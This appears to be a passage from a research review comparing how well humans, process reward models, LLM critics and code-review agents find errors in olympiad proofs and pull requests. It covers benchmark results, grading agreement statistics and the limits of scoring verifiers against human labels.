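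The Qwen PRMs score well above chance at finding the first error, though they are still far too unreliable to use alone. Pandit and colleagues write that the PRMs do significantly worse than random guessing at this task, but this is too harsh because they define a random guesser as a checker that is right about half of the flawed solutions and half of the correct ones. A real guesser would also have to pick the right step. If it flagged half of all solutions at random and pointed to one of nine steps at random, it would name the right step in about 6% of the flawed solutions and pass 50% of the correct ones, which gives an F1 of about 10.

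Part of the gap between labeling steps and finding the first error comes from the prompt. The step-by-step prompt described earlier, which helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, also raised GPT-5's first-error score from 69.7 to 75.7 and gpt-oss-20B's from 45.3 to 57.8. Finding the first error was still harder than judging the whole solution.

#### Why the weaker verifiers fail

Weak verifiers mostly fail by approving almost everything. From the strongest verifier to the weakest, the share of wrong steps caught fell almost to zero, while the share of correct steps passed rose almost to 100%. A model that can't follow a proof well enough to find its errors also rarely objects to correct steps. The ranking roughly matched how well the models solve hard problems themselves.

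Pandit and colleagues compared the verdicts of a fairly strong open critic, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, with the annotators' comments. In a solution to an algebra problem from the 2023 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. The annotators noted that two polynomials can be equal at one point and still have different coefficients. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap. In a solution to a problem from the 2024 shortlist, Claude Sonnet 4 split the argument into cases but left out a branch, and the critic accepted that step too.

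Both are errors of omission. The critic has no false equation to recalculate and must notice what the argument is missing. This may be why a critic that is good at arithmetic can do badly on proofs, though two examples from one model are weak evidence for it.

The researchers also tested whether checking is easier than solving by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. On nearly all problems, each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier need not be as strong as the model it checks. But this test is easier to pass than it looks. If 60% of the steps in a solution are correct, a checker that approves every step is right about 60% of them, which equals the writer's score. A checker beats that score if it flags more incorrect steps than correct ones. The result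 is some evidence of checking ability, but it doesn't show that a weak verifier could supervise a strong writer.

#### Why there is no human score

In Hard2Verify, people's only role was to write the reference labels and review them in three further rounds. No separate group of people checked the same solutions under the verifiers' conditions, so there is no human result to compare with GPT-5's score of 70.

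To measure how well humans locate first errors, researchers would have to keep some equally qualified people out of the labeling, give them only the problem and the trace, and record the first step each of them objects to before any discussion. The double grading in the Open Proof Corpus comes close to this for whole proofs. It provides no figure for first errors because judges had to give a verdict with a justification but did not have to comment on particular sentences.

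### How well people locate errors in short traces

Researchers have measured how well people locate errors in solutions to much easier problems. Zhou and colleagues, as described earlier, found that people who read plain-text solutions to grade-school problems succeeded 73.5% of the time. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, studied how the layout of the trace affects such rates, and the effect seems to be large.

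The researchers recruited participants through announcements in classes at their university, required only that they be adults who read English comfortably, and analyzed the responses of 50. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), HotPotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and BBH (logic and symbol puzzles). GPT-5 wrote all the traces, giving its reasoning for each problem in six formats. The researchers kept only problems where all six traces reached the correct answer, and 27 of the first 140 candidates passed. The traces were short, averaging 3.8 steps.

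The researchers then planted one error in some of the traces and checked by hand that there was only one. The error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Participants chose the step they thought contained the error, "no error" or "cannot determine". The table shows how often they raised a false alarm on a correct trace and how often they located the error in a flawed one. The last column shows the share who preferred each format overall.

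| Format | What the reader sees | False alarms | Error located | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The answer, without unfolded reasoning | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Chain of thought | Plain steps in order | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Self-consistency | The majority-vote chain and its agreement score | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan-and-solve | A plan, then its execution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
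| Least-to-most | A series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| Buffer of thoughts | A general template, then its use on the problem | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

With plain steps, participants located nearly every planted error and rarely raised false alarms. When a general template came before the solution, they located about half of the errors. Most participants nevertheless preferred a format other than plain steps. The least-to-most format got the most votes for making errors easiest to locate, although it produced the most false alarms. Readers' opinions about which format helps them check are therefore a poor substitute for measuring how well they check.

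The sample is small, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. Each participant judged one problem in all six formats, so each row is based on at most 50 judgments, split between correct and flawed traces. If about half the traces were correct, false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would correspond to two and five false alarms.

A participant who saw the same problem six times, sometimes with an error and sometimes without, could compare the versions. Random ordering spreads that advantage across the formats but doesn't remove it. For HotPotQA, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the least-to-most and buffer-of-thoughts traces, so only those two formats' localization rates include factual questions. The table also pools all three problem sets, so none of its rates is a purely mathematical result.

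No PRM or critic judged these traces. The students' 95.5% cannot be compared directly with GPT-5's first-error score on Hard2Verify, because the students checked four-step problems with planted errors and GPT-5 checked nine-step olympiad proofs with natural ones. The study shows that human accuracy on a single kind of material can vary by some 40 points with the presentation. Researchers comparing people with verifiers should choose the layout for human readers as carefully as they choose the prompt for the models.

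### Grading a proof out of seven

Olympiad graders usually give each solution from 0 to 7 points. A grader must find the errors and decide how much of the argument still holds, so the task falls between a yes-or-no verdict and a critique. Automated results are hardest to interpret on this task because researchers report agreement in several ways, and some make automated graders look far better than others do.

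Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, describe ProofAutoGrader, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted with the problem, the solution to be graded, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Human experts and ProofAutoGrader both graded solutions by 14 public models to 60 proof problems. The correlation between the models' average human and automated grades was 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones. Across 170 internal systems, it was 0.87 on the harder problems.

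These correlations describe how well ProofAutoGrader ranks models, not how well it grades a single proof. Suppose an automated grader is typically off by two points on each solution, in random directions. The typical error of its average over 30 problems is 2/√30, or about 0.4 points, so its averages will track the human ones closely even though its individual grades are poor. A correlation also ignores a constant bias, so a grader that gives every solution one point too many can still have a perfect correlation.

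The same researchers also tested how well models grade single solutions, and the results were much worse. Their benchmark, IMO-GradingBench, has 1,000 solutions with human grades, which they sorted into four categories: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). The categories are about equal in size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Models saw only the problem and the solution. The best model, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model ProofAutoGrader uses, did so 44.3% of the time.

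Luong and colleagues give two reasons for the difference, the averaging and the missing reference material. The harder question, which asks for a category instead of a yes or no, must also explain much of the gap between o3's 54.0% here and its 83.1% on the Open Proof Corpus. A model that calls an almost correct proof "correct" is wrong here, but on the Open Proof Corpus it may well agree with a judge whose guidelines allow small slips. Deciding between 0 points and a few points is hard too. On the 840 solutions from the fourteen public models, ProofAutoGrader most often confused the incorrect and partial categories, a mistake that wouldn't count on a yes-or-no test.

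The automated grader also made more serious mistakes. It sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes penalized correct solutions for taking an unconventional approach. The reference solution may contribute to these mistaken penalties, since it shows the grader one way to solve the problem. Luong and colleagues recommend using it alongside human graders when the grade of an individual proof matters.

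Checking final answers is easier. A similar grader, also built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked whether the last line of each solution matched a stored answer and agreed with people on 791 of 800.

#### People and models on the same planted errors

Luong and colleagues use the human grades as the reference labels, so they report no score for the human graders. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured how well two people agreed when grading the same solutions as the models. They built their test set of 48 solutions, Trojan-Bench, from official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. For each flawed version, they picked a target grade at random and inserted errors that would lower the solution to that grade under the marking scheme. The most common inserted errors were logical gaps (27), misapplied theorems (18) and conceptual errors (12).

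The study's main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the observed disagreement between two graders with the disagreement that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49.

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of solutions to which one grader gave i points and the other j points, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The weights are squared, so a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. Ospanov and colleagues adopt 0.70 as a minimum, following a guideline from automated scoring in education.

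The two annotators reached 0.76, gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions, and were within one point on 85%. The table compares this with several models that graded in a single pass with the reference solution and the marking scheme. Bias is the average number of points by which a model graded too high (+) or too low (−).

| Grader | Kappa | Same grade | Average difference | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
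| Two annotators, compared with each other | 0.76 | 58% | 0.6 points | about 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | 38% | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 29% | 1.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.47 | 36% | 1.6 | +1.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 25% | 2.2 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 0.23 | 23% | 2.4 | +2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 17% | 3.1 | +3.1 |

No model reached 0.70, even with a majority vote over 16 attempts. The vote raised agreement by only about 5% over a single pass, which fits Pandit and colleagues' finding that repeated quick judgments add little. Reasoning helped far more, as the two rows for DeepSeek-V4-Flash show. The study includes models from 2026, so outdated models alone don't explain the gap between people and models, although stronger models have come out since.

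Most of the models in the table graded too generously, GPT-4o by three points. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, agreement fell to 0.53 at best, and at least some models became too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more than one point too many with the reference material and about half a point too few without it. The test's design may partly explain the generous grading. Each flawed solution is an official solution with an error introduced, so a model that compares the two will find that most of the text matches. A model's own failed attempt would seldom resemble the reference as closely, so the generous bias might be smaller there.

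Two small models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without the reference material. Ospanov and colleagues found that such models often could not follow the official solution and made things up. This and the mixed results from Dekoninck and colleagues and from Srivatsa and colleagues suggest that a worked solution helps only checkers that can use it.

The evidence for a human advantage has several weaknesses. The comparison uses only 48 solutions to six problems and two annotators. The research team wrote the flawed solutions and graded them, and people who know how such errors are made may agree with one another more than outside graders would. The human figure also measures agreement between the two annotators, while the model figures measure agreement with the final grade. Still, the gap in average difference (0.6 points for humans, 1.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash) is large enough that these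 weaknesses probably do not explain all of it. Very few of the solutions are free of planted errors, so the test measures false alarms poorly.

Errors planted by people were somewhat harder for the models than errors planted by Claude Opus 4.6 through an automated procedure. On 48 solutions of each kind, kappa was on average 0.07 lower for the human-made set. A test built only from machine-planted errors could therefore make verifiers look slightly better than they are.

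#### Arguing for every grade

Ospanov and colleagues improved the models' grading by changing the procedure and leaving the models as they were. Their method, MABGrader, starts from the idea that it is easier to evaluate a proposed grade than to produce one. A model first writes a justification for each grade from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as a judge and rates how fair a grade and its justification are, on a scale that the researchers convert to run from 0 to 1. It has 16 rounds of rating. After rating each grade once, the method chooses which grade to rate next by the highest value of

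average rating so far + c√(2 ln t / N),

where t is the round, N is the number of times the judge has already rated that grade, and c is a constant that the researchers set to 0.25. The second term favors grades with few ratings, so the method spends most of its effort on promising grades without abandoning the others too early.

With the reference material, this method raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with a majority vote of 16 using the strongest standard prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66. All three scores are below the annotators' 0.76. The method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't be used on most new mathematics.

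PRMs also had a limited role in this experiment. Each critic graded a solution 16 times, and a PRM chose which answer to keep. The two PRMs rarely improved on a majority vote with the same prompt. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the critic, they scored 0.60 and 0.61, against 0.64 for the vote. With Kimi K2.5, they scored 0.15 and 0.12, against 0.28. One PRM did better than the vote with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scoring 0.50 against 0.45.

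Ospanov and colleagues included people, critics and PRMs in one study of the same 48 solutions. But the PRMs scored the critics' gradings and never judged the proofs, so we can't tell whether a PRM would have found the planted errors that the annotators found. None of the other studies included all three. Pandit and colleagues compared PRMs with critics, Dekoninck and colleagues compared critics with people, and Lim and colleagues tested only people.

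## Comparisons on code

Code offers evidence that most written proofs don't, because researchers can run it and because bugs that reviewers miss often surface later, when users report them and developers fix them. Early comparisons made little use of this evidence. The 2024 CriticGPT study by McAleese and colleagues relied mainly on bugs that people had inserted and on human ratings of critiques. Its models are long out of date, but few later studies have compared people, models, and people assisted by models on the same code, as it did.

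### The CriticGPT study

The study compared four kinds of reviewer on short, mostly Python answers: contractors working alone, ChatGPT, CriticGPT, and contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique. Both models were trained from the same GPT-4 checkpoint. ChatGPT had more training overall, but after the checkpoint CriticGPT was trained only on writing critiques. In the blind ratings, no contractor rated their own critiques.

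On planted bugs, both models caught substantially more than the contractors did alone, and raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural errors the preference was weaker:

| Comparison on natural errors | How often raters preferred the first | Reported interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against contractors alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractors with CriticGPT against contractors alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
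| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The intervals look narrow because they are 69% confidence intervals. The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, with the first row running from roughly 58% to 67%. The intervals in the first two rows overlap, so these data don't show whether raters preferred the assisted contractors' critiques or CriticGPT's own. The 63% in OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, comes from the last row and is easy to confuse with the nearly identical figure for CriticGPT against people.

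The choice of bugs probably explains much of the drop from over 80% to 63%, since a person had already caught every natural error. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on planted bugs and learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among them.

The contractors' critiques contained far fewer invented bugs and nitpicks (trivial complaints) than either model's, and CriticGPT's contained fewer than ChatGPT's. In its review of the file-path function described earlier, CriticGPT found the real security hole but also raised a false alarm, warning that opening files only for reading might create vulnerabilities.

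Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started with its critique already filled in on their form. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and more comprehensive than those of unassisted contractors. Their rate of invented bugs and nitpicks was lower than CriticGPT's but higher than that of unassisted contractors. Deleting comments would produce this pattern, since it removes false alarms but doesn't help catch bugs that the model missed.

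*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a controlled experiment with 29 professional developers. Those who started from an automated review concentrated on the places it flagged. They found more low-severity problems than developers who worked unaided, but no more high-severity ones.

#### Force sampling beam search

Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones, so McAleese and colleagues built *force sampling beam search*, a search procedure that lets an operator choose the balance between the two. It uses a *reward model*, trained on the contractors' ratings, to predict how highly a rater would score a critique.

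The procedure makes CriticGPT begin a comment by opening a quotation from the code, and samples four ways of continuing. The reward model scores the four, and the best two survive. CriticGPT must then add another comment to each, again in four versions, and the procedure repeats until there have been four rounds. This yields 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The one with the highest value of

r + λh

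wins, where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages, and λ is a bonus for length.

As an invented example, suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has four comments and a score of 0.7. With λ = 0.1, the shorter critique has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.1. With λ = 0.2, the longer one does, 1.5 to 1.4. The researchers tried four values of λ, and the average number of quoted passages per critique ranged from two to five depending on the value. Their standard version of CriticGPT averaged four.

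The settings range from short critiques with few false alarms to long ones with many. On natural errors, the assisted contractors wrote more comprehensive critiques than the model could write alone at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers don't know which setting would be best for collecting training data. They would have to train a separate model with each one to find out.

#### Scores against written critiques

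The study also included a checker that resembles a process reward model but scores a whole program instead of each step. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers, which they call discriminators, to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

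A model asked to write out what is wrong may therefore find bugs that a model trained to give a single score misses. But the researchers picked the classifier's worst cases, where almost any other checker would look good by comparison, so the result doesn't establish that critics are better overall.

#### Second looks at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without the search procedure, on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. Whenever the critique reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time.

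The 24% rate applies only to answers that CriticGPT flagged, while the 6% rate applies to "flawless" answers in general. Suppose there are 1,000 such answers and CriticGPT flags 250. Re-checking those 250 would downgrade 60 answers, the same number as re-checking all 1,000 without critiques. CriticGPT would have reduced the re-checking by three quarters without increasing the number of bad answers found. If it flagged 500, re-checking them would downgrade 120 answers.

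The reviewers also had different information. A critique can help a reviewer find a real error, but it can also lead them to accept an invented one, and there was no independent standard to tell these cases apart. Researchers could separate the two effects by having some contractors re-check the flagged answers without seeing the critiques.

#### Why the contractors did badly

McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked the domain knowledge a task needed, and some of the planted bugs were very hard to spot.

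The contractors' lower catch rate has as much to do with reviewing style as with skill. Longer critiques catch more bugs, so contractors who listed every suspicion would probably have caught more bugs and raised more false alarms. Listing fewer suspicions therefore partly explains both their lower catch rate and their lower false-alarm rate. A fairer test would compare people and models at the same false-alarm rate.

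The reviewers lacked domain knowledge because of whom OpenAI hired and how it assigned the work. An engineer reviewing their own project's code would usually know its libraries. The difficulty of the bugs is the weakest explanation for the gap between people and models. Contractors had tried to make the bugs hard for critics, which can explain why people scored low. But the models faced the same bugs, so difficulty doesn't explain why they scored higher unless the bugs were harder for people.

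The setting also limits how far the result generalizes. Answers in the training data averaged roughly 300 to 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a review covered a single short program with no other files to consult. The study didn't test bugs spread over many lines. The rate of invented bugs and nitpicks was high even for CriticGPT.

One experiment in the study used the results of running the code as ground truth. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running either. Critiques from an early model did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to find solutions that fooled people but sampled only one critique of each. They still expect that more capable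 critics could help in this setting.

### Whole pull requests

Most professional review concerns *pull requests*, proposed changes to a shared codebase that other developers examine before merging them. A pull request may change a dozen files, and its bugs may depend on code it doesn't change. Since 2025, researchers have mostly tested *review agents*, which can search the whole codebase and sometimes run it.

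OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT is an agent that can read the whole repository and run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with this access than when it saw only the changed lines. Changing CriticGPT's length bonus, by contrast, could improve one rate only by worsening the other.

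#### Human comments as the standard

The simplest way to score a review agent is to check whether it makes the same comments as human reviewers. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the 447 quality improvements that people suggested on 179 pull requests. It raised many other issues, and about 40% of those were meaningful. If the human comments were the reference labels, these meaningful issues would all count as false alarms.

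*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) removes some of the subjectivity by turning human comments into executable tests. A review earns credit if it leads to a code change that passes the tests. However, the tests cover only issues that people raised, and automated reviewers in this benchmark often focused on different aspects of the code than people did.

Whether developers act on a comment is another imperfect measure, since they may reject a correct suggestion because it comes from a bot, or accept a colleague's poor one to avoid conflict. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that developers adopted 56.5% of code suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from AI agents. A gap of 40 points is hard to attribute entirely to such social factors. *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review* (2025) reports that, on industrial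 C# projects, human comments were rated higher than those of fine-tuned models on both information and relevance.

#### Bugs that developers later fixed

Bugs that developers confirmed by fixing them are a better standard. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind *Beyond the First Error*) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark of such bugs. Half of its 1,000 open-source tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer pointed out and the author fixed before merging. The rest contain a bug that got past review and was fixed later. The researchers traced each later fix back to the pull request that introduced the bug. They checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have found.

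The agents didn't know that each change contained a bug. They listed their findings in order of severity, and three language models voted on whether any finding matched the known bug. This table gives the share of bugs that some of the agents caught.

| Model | Bugs reviewers caught: top finding | Bugs reviewers caught: top five | Bugs that escaped: top five | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
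| Claude Opus 5 | 48.3% | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.4% | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0% | 43.0% | 23.0% | 2.9 |

Claude Opus 5 caught nearly two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which is strong evidence that an agent can add to ordinary review. Some of its lead over the other large models comes from reporting at least twice as many findings. On bugs that reviewers caught, it is three to five points ahead when only the top finding counts and 10 to 20 points ahead when the top five count.

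Prompting has a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues told the models to be more comprehensive, the share of bugs caught in the top five findings rose by five or six percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5, which already wrote long reviews, gained almost nothing.

The paper also reports that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9%, and the two combined caught 82.1%. The human figure doesn't measure reviewers' skill, because the researchers defined one half of the benchmark as bugs that reviewers had caught and the other half as bugs they had missed. The combined figure is the average of 100% on the first half and 64.2% on the second, so it would change with a different mixture of bugs.

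The results for *Sashiko*, the Linux Foundation's review system for the Linux kernel, are easy to misread in the same way. Its developers report that it found 53.6% of the bugs in a set of 1,000 recent fixes, and they call this in some sense above the human level because human reviewers had missed all of those bugs. But people score zero on such a set by construction, just as Sashiko would on a set made only of bugs it had missed. The 53.6% is a useful estimate of how many escaped bugs the system could catch, but it doesn't measure how many of the bugs that people catch it would miss. On CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught.

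Older and simpler agents did worse. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) collected 174 verified pull requests that had introduced bugs into Python projects. The best agents, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and revised their own reviews before submitting them, found about a third of the bugs. GPT-5-mini, the only model in both benchmarks, found 33.7% of the bugs here and 33.4% of the escaped bugs in CRBugBench. The bugs and instructions differed, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the higher scores in CRBugBench come mainly from stronger models rather than easier bugs.

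Both benchmarks use public code, which the models may have seen in training along with the fixes. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested agents on 800 tasks from two private repositories at one large company, and performance fell by as much as 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible from the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones, but this difference explained only a fifth of the drop. Unfamiliar code and missing project knowledge probably explain much of the rest, and having seen the public fixes may also have raised the models' scores on the public code.

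#### Finding the file but not the bug

Across six large models, agents on CRBugBench opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and reported something about that file in 80.2%, but they described the bug itself in only 56.2%. Checkers of mathematical proofs can also come close to an error without identifying it.

Some agents accepted what the author said about the code. In one task from Selenium, a browser-testing tool, the author described what a condition was supposed to do in both a code comment and the pull request description. The condition did something else, and every model approved it. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 used the faulty line as its example of correct code when checking the rest of the file.

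Running the code could expose some of these mistakes, but agents did so in only about 8% of their turns. When Claude Opus 5 ran code, it sometimes found bugs that the others missed. For yt-dlp, a video downloader, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on them, and reported that the code found livestream identifiers on only two of the nine pages tested.

### False alarms in code review

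A later fix shows that one bug was real, but not that an agent's other findings are wrong. A finding that doesn't match the known bug may be a false alarm or another real bug that nobody has fixed. Benchmarks built from later fixes are therefore much better for measuring the share of known bugs an agent finds than for measuring its false alarms.

Pereira and colleagues used language models to judge whether each review comment was useful, whether or not it named the known bug. The models judged 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist, a commercial agent, to be useful, but the agent caught only 8.1% of the known bugs. The usefulness scores also depended on the judge, and even three expert developers agreed with one another only 48% to 75% of the time when they labelled the same 60 reviews.

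Code known to be correct gives a cleaner test. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked models whether programs met their stated requirements and found that the models often rejected correct ones. More elaborate prompts, such as those asking for an explanation and a proposed fix, could make this worse. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025), models proposed incorrect changes to as many as 24.8% of correct code blocks. Neither result can be compared directly with human performance, because no people reviewed the same programs.

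*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models on 150 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 29% of the bugs (recall), and 49% of its findings were correct (precision). The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported fewer findings, with a recall of 25% and a precision of 56%.

Precision also depends on what counts as one alarm. Linux kernel developers argued over this in 2026, when, as Alden (2026), in *The role of LLMs in patch review*, recounts, the maintainer Andrew Morton proposed that authors should have to respond to Sashiko's comments. Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%. According to *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), another maintainer, Lorenzo Stoakes, objected that this was the rate per review and not per comment. Suppose every review contains three comments and counts as a hit if at least one is right. If each comment is right with probability p, independently, then

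1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.6,

which gives p of about 26%. A developer would then have to read nearly four comments to find a correct one. Sashiko's developers put its false-positive rate well within 20%, based on limited manual checks, and describe most of those cases as a grey area.

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately made OpenAI's reviewer miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, since developers ignore a noisy tool. They weigh a possible comment by

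P × S − V − (1 − P) × F,

where P is the probability that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the damage from a false alarm. A comment is worth making if P is greater than (V + F)/(S + F). If S is 60, V is 10 and F is 20, for example, P must be above 37.5%. A reviewer tuned in this way will look weak on a benchmark that counts only the bugs found.

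### Which kinds of bug each finds

On CRBugBench, agents did better with severe bugs than with minor ones, and much better with bugs visible in the changed lines than with those that required wider knowledge of the project. They did worse on large changes. Pereira and colleagues also found that the two GPT-5 models did better with severe bugs, catching 46% to 49% of high-severity bugs and about 26% of medium ones when the models revised their reviews. Two smaller open models showed no clear difference by severity.

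*Bigger Isn't Always Better* found larger differences between types of bug. All five models caught about 70% of security bugs but only 13% to 25% of logic bugs, and four of the five caught no performance bugs. Security flaws often follow familiar patterns, but finding a logic bug requires knowing what the program is meant to do.

Yang and colleagues also compared people with agents, using odds ratios adjusted for other features of the change. A ratio above 1 favours people. The ratio was 2.7 for maintainability problems, 0.59 for reliability problems and 0.45 for severe bugs. They conclude that people are better at keeping code easy to maintain, while agents are better at finding subtle but serious bugs.

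The way the researchers collected the bugs could produce much of this pattern. A bug counts as a human miss only if someone later reported and fixed it. Users report crashes, but few people report confusing code, and the researchers excluded refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) from the later fixes. Maintainability problems that reviewers missed therefore rarely entered the benchmark, while severe bugs they missed were especially likely to. This makes people look better at finding maintainability problems, and worse at finding severe bugs, than they are.

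Review comments provide some independent evidence that humans and AI focus on different things. Zhong and colleagues found that over 95% of AI comments were about improving code or detecting defects. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change, discussed testing and shared knowledge with colleagues. These additional comments rarely locate a bug, so a comparison of bugs caught leaves them out.

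### Code written by agents

Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's automated code reviewer on problems that developers had already confirmed in the company's own code. The reviewer found more of these problems in human-written code than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the difference grew when the reviewer had less computation. Because the confirmed problems came from comments by an earlier automated reviewer, the test excludes any problem that both reviewers would miss.

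The difference was smaller in everyday use. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 53% of its comments on human-written ones. Both rates are far above the 16.6% adoption rate that Zhong and colleagues found for AI suggestions, probably in part because OpenAI tuned its reviewer to comment only when fairly sure. The measures also differ, since an author can respond to a comment without adopting the change it suggests.

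Human review of agent-written code is harder to measure. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. Maintainers may have read some of these without commenting, so 61% is an upper limit on the share that nobody checked.

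## Scoring verifiers against human labels

For code, researchers can sometimes check a verdict against something other than a person's opinion, such as a failing test or a bug that developers later fixed. For a proof in ordinary language, the reference label is usually whatever one or more people decided after reading it. Most scores for mathematical verifiers are therefore open to a charge of circularity. The argument has three premises:

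1. The reference labels come from people.
2. People sometimes overlook errors and sometimes object to sound steps.
3. A verifier's score measures how often it agrees with the labels.

A verifier scored against human labels gets no credit when it is right and the labeler is wrong. The score alone can't show that a verifier is better than the people who labeled the traces, because the best possible score is perfect agreement with them.

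The first conclusion is hard to dispute, but the second holds only if we don't know how the errors of people and verifiers are related. Suppose two judges and a verifier make mistakes independently. If the verifier matches the first judge's labels more often than the second judge does, it must make fewer mistakes than the second judge. In the Open Proof Corpus, the judges agreed with each other on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them graded, and GPT-5 matched the label on 90.8% of the test proofs. If all the errors were independent, each judge would be wrong about 5.1% of the time and GPT-5 about 4.6% of the time. That difference is far too small to be meaningful on 292 proofs, but a larger one would be evidence that GPT-5 was better. However, a verifier also matches more labels when it makes the same mistakes as the judges.

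### How many labels are wrong

The 5% figure comes from a calculation by Dekoninck and colleagues. If each judge is wrong with probability p, two judges who err independently agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p of about 5%. They take this as a sign that the labels contain little noise.

The judges' errors are probably not independent, though. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, and an error that one expert overlooks is probably easier for another to overlook too. The judges also followed the same guidelines and read the same official solution when there was one. When both miss an error, they agree, and the proof's label looks reliable.

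Let r be the correlation between the two judges' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same proofs. Both are wrong with probability p² + rp(1 − p), so exactly one is wrong, and the two disagree, with probability

2p(1 − p)(1 − r).

The disagreement rate is 9.6%, but Dekoninck and colleagues' data don't determine r. The table shows what different values would imply.

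| Correlation between judges' errors (r) | Error rate of each judge | Share of labels a perfect verifier would match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 94.9% |
| 0.25 | 6.9% | 93.1% |
| 0.5 | 10.8% | 89.2% |

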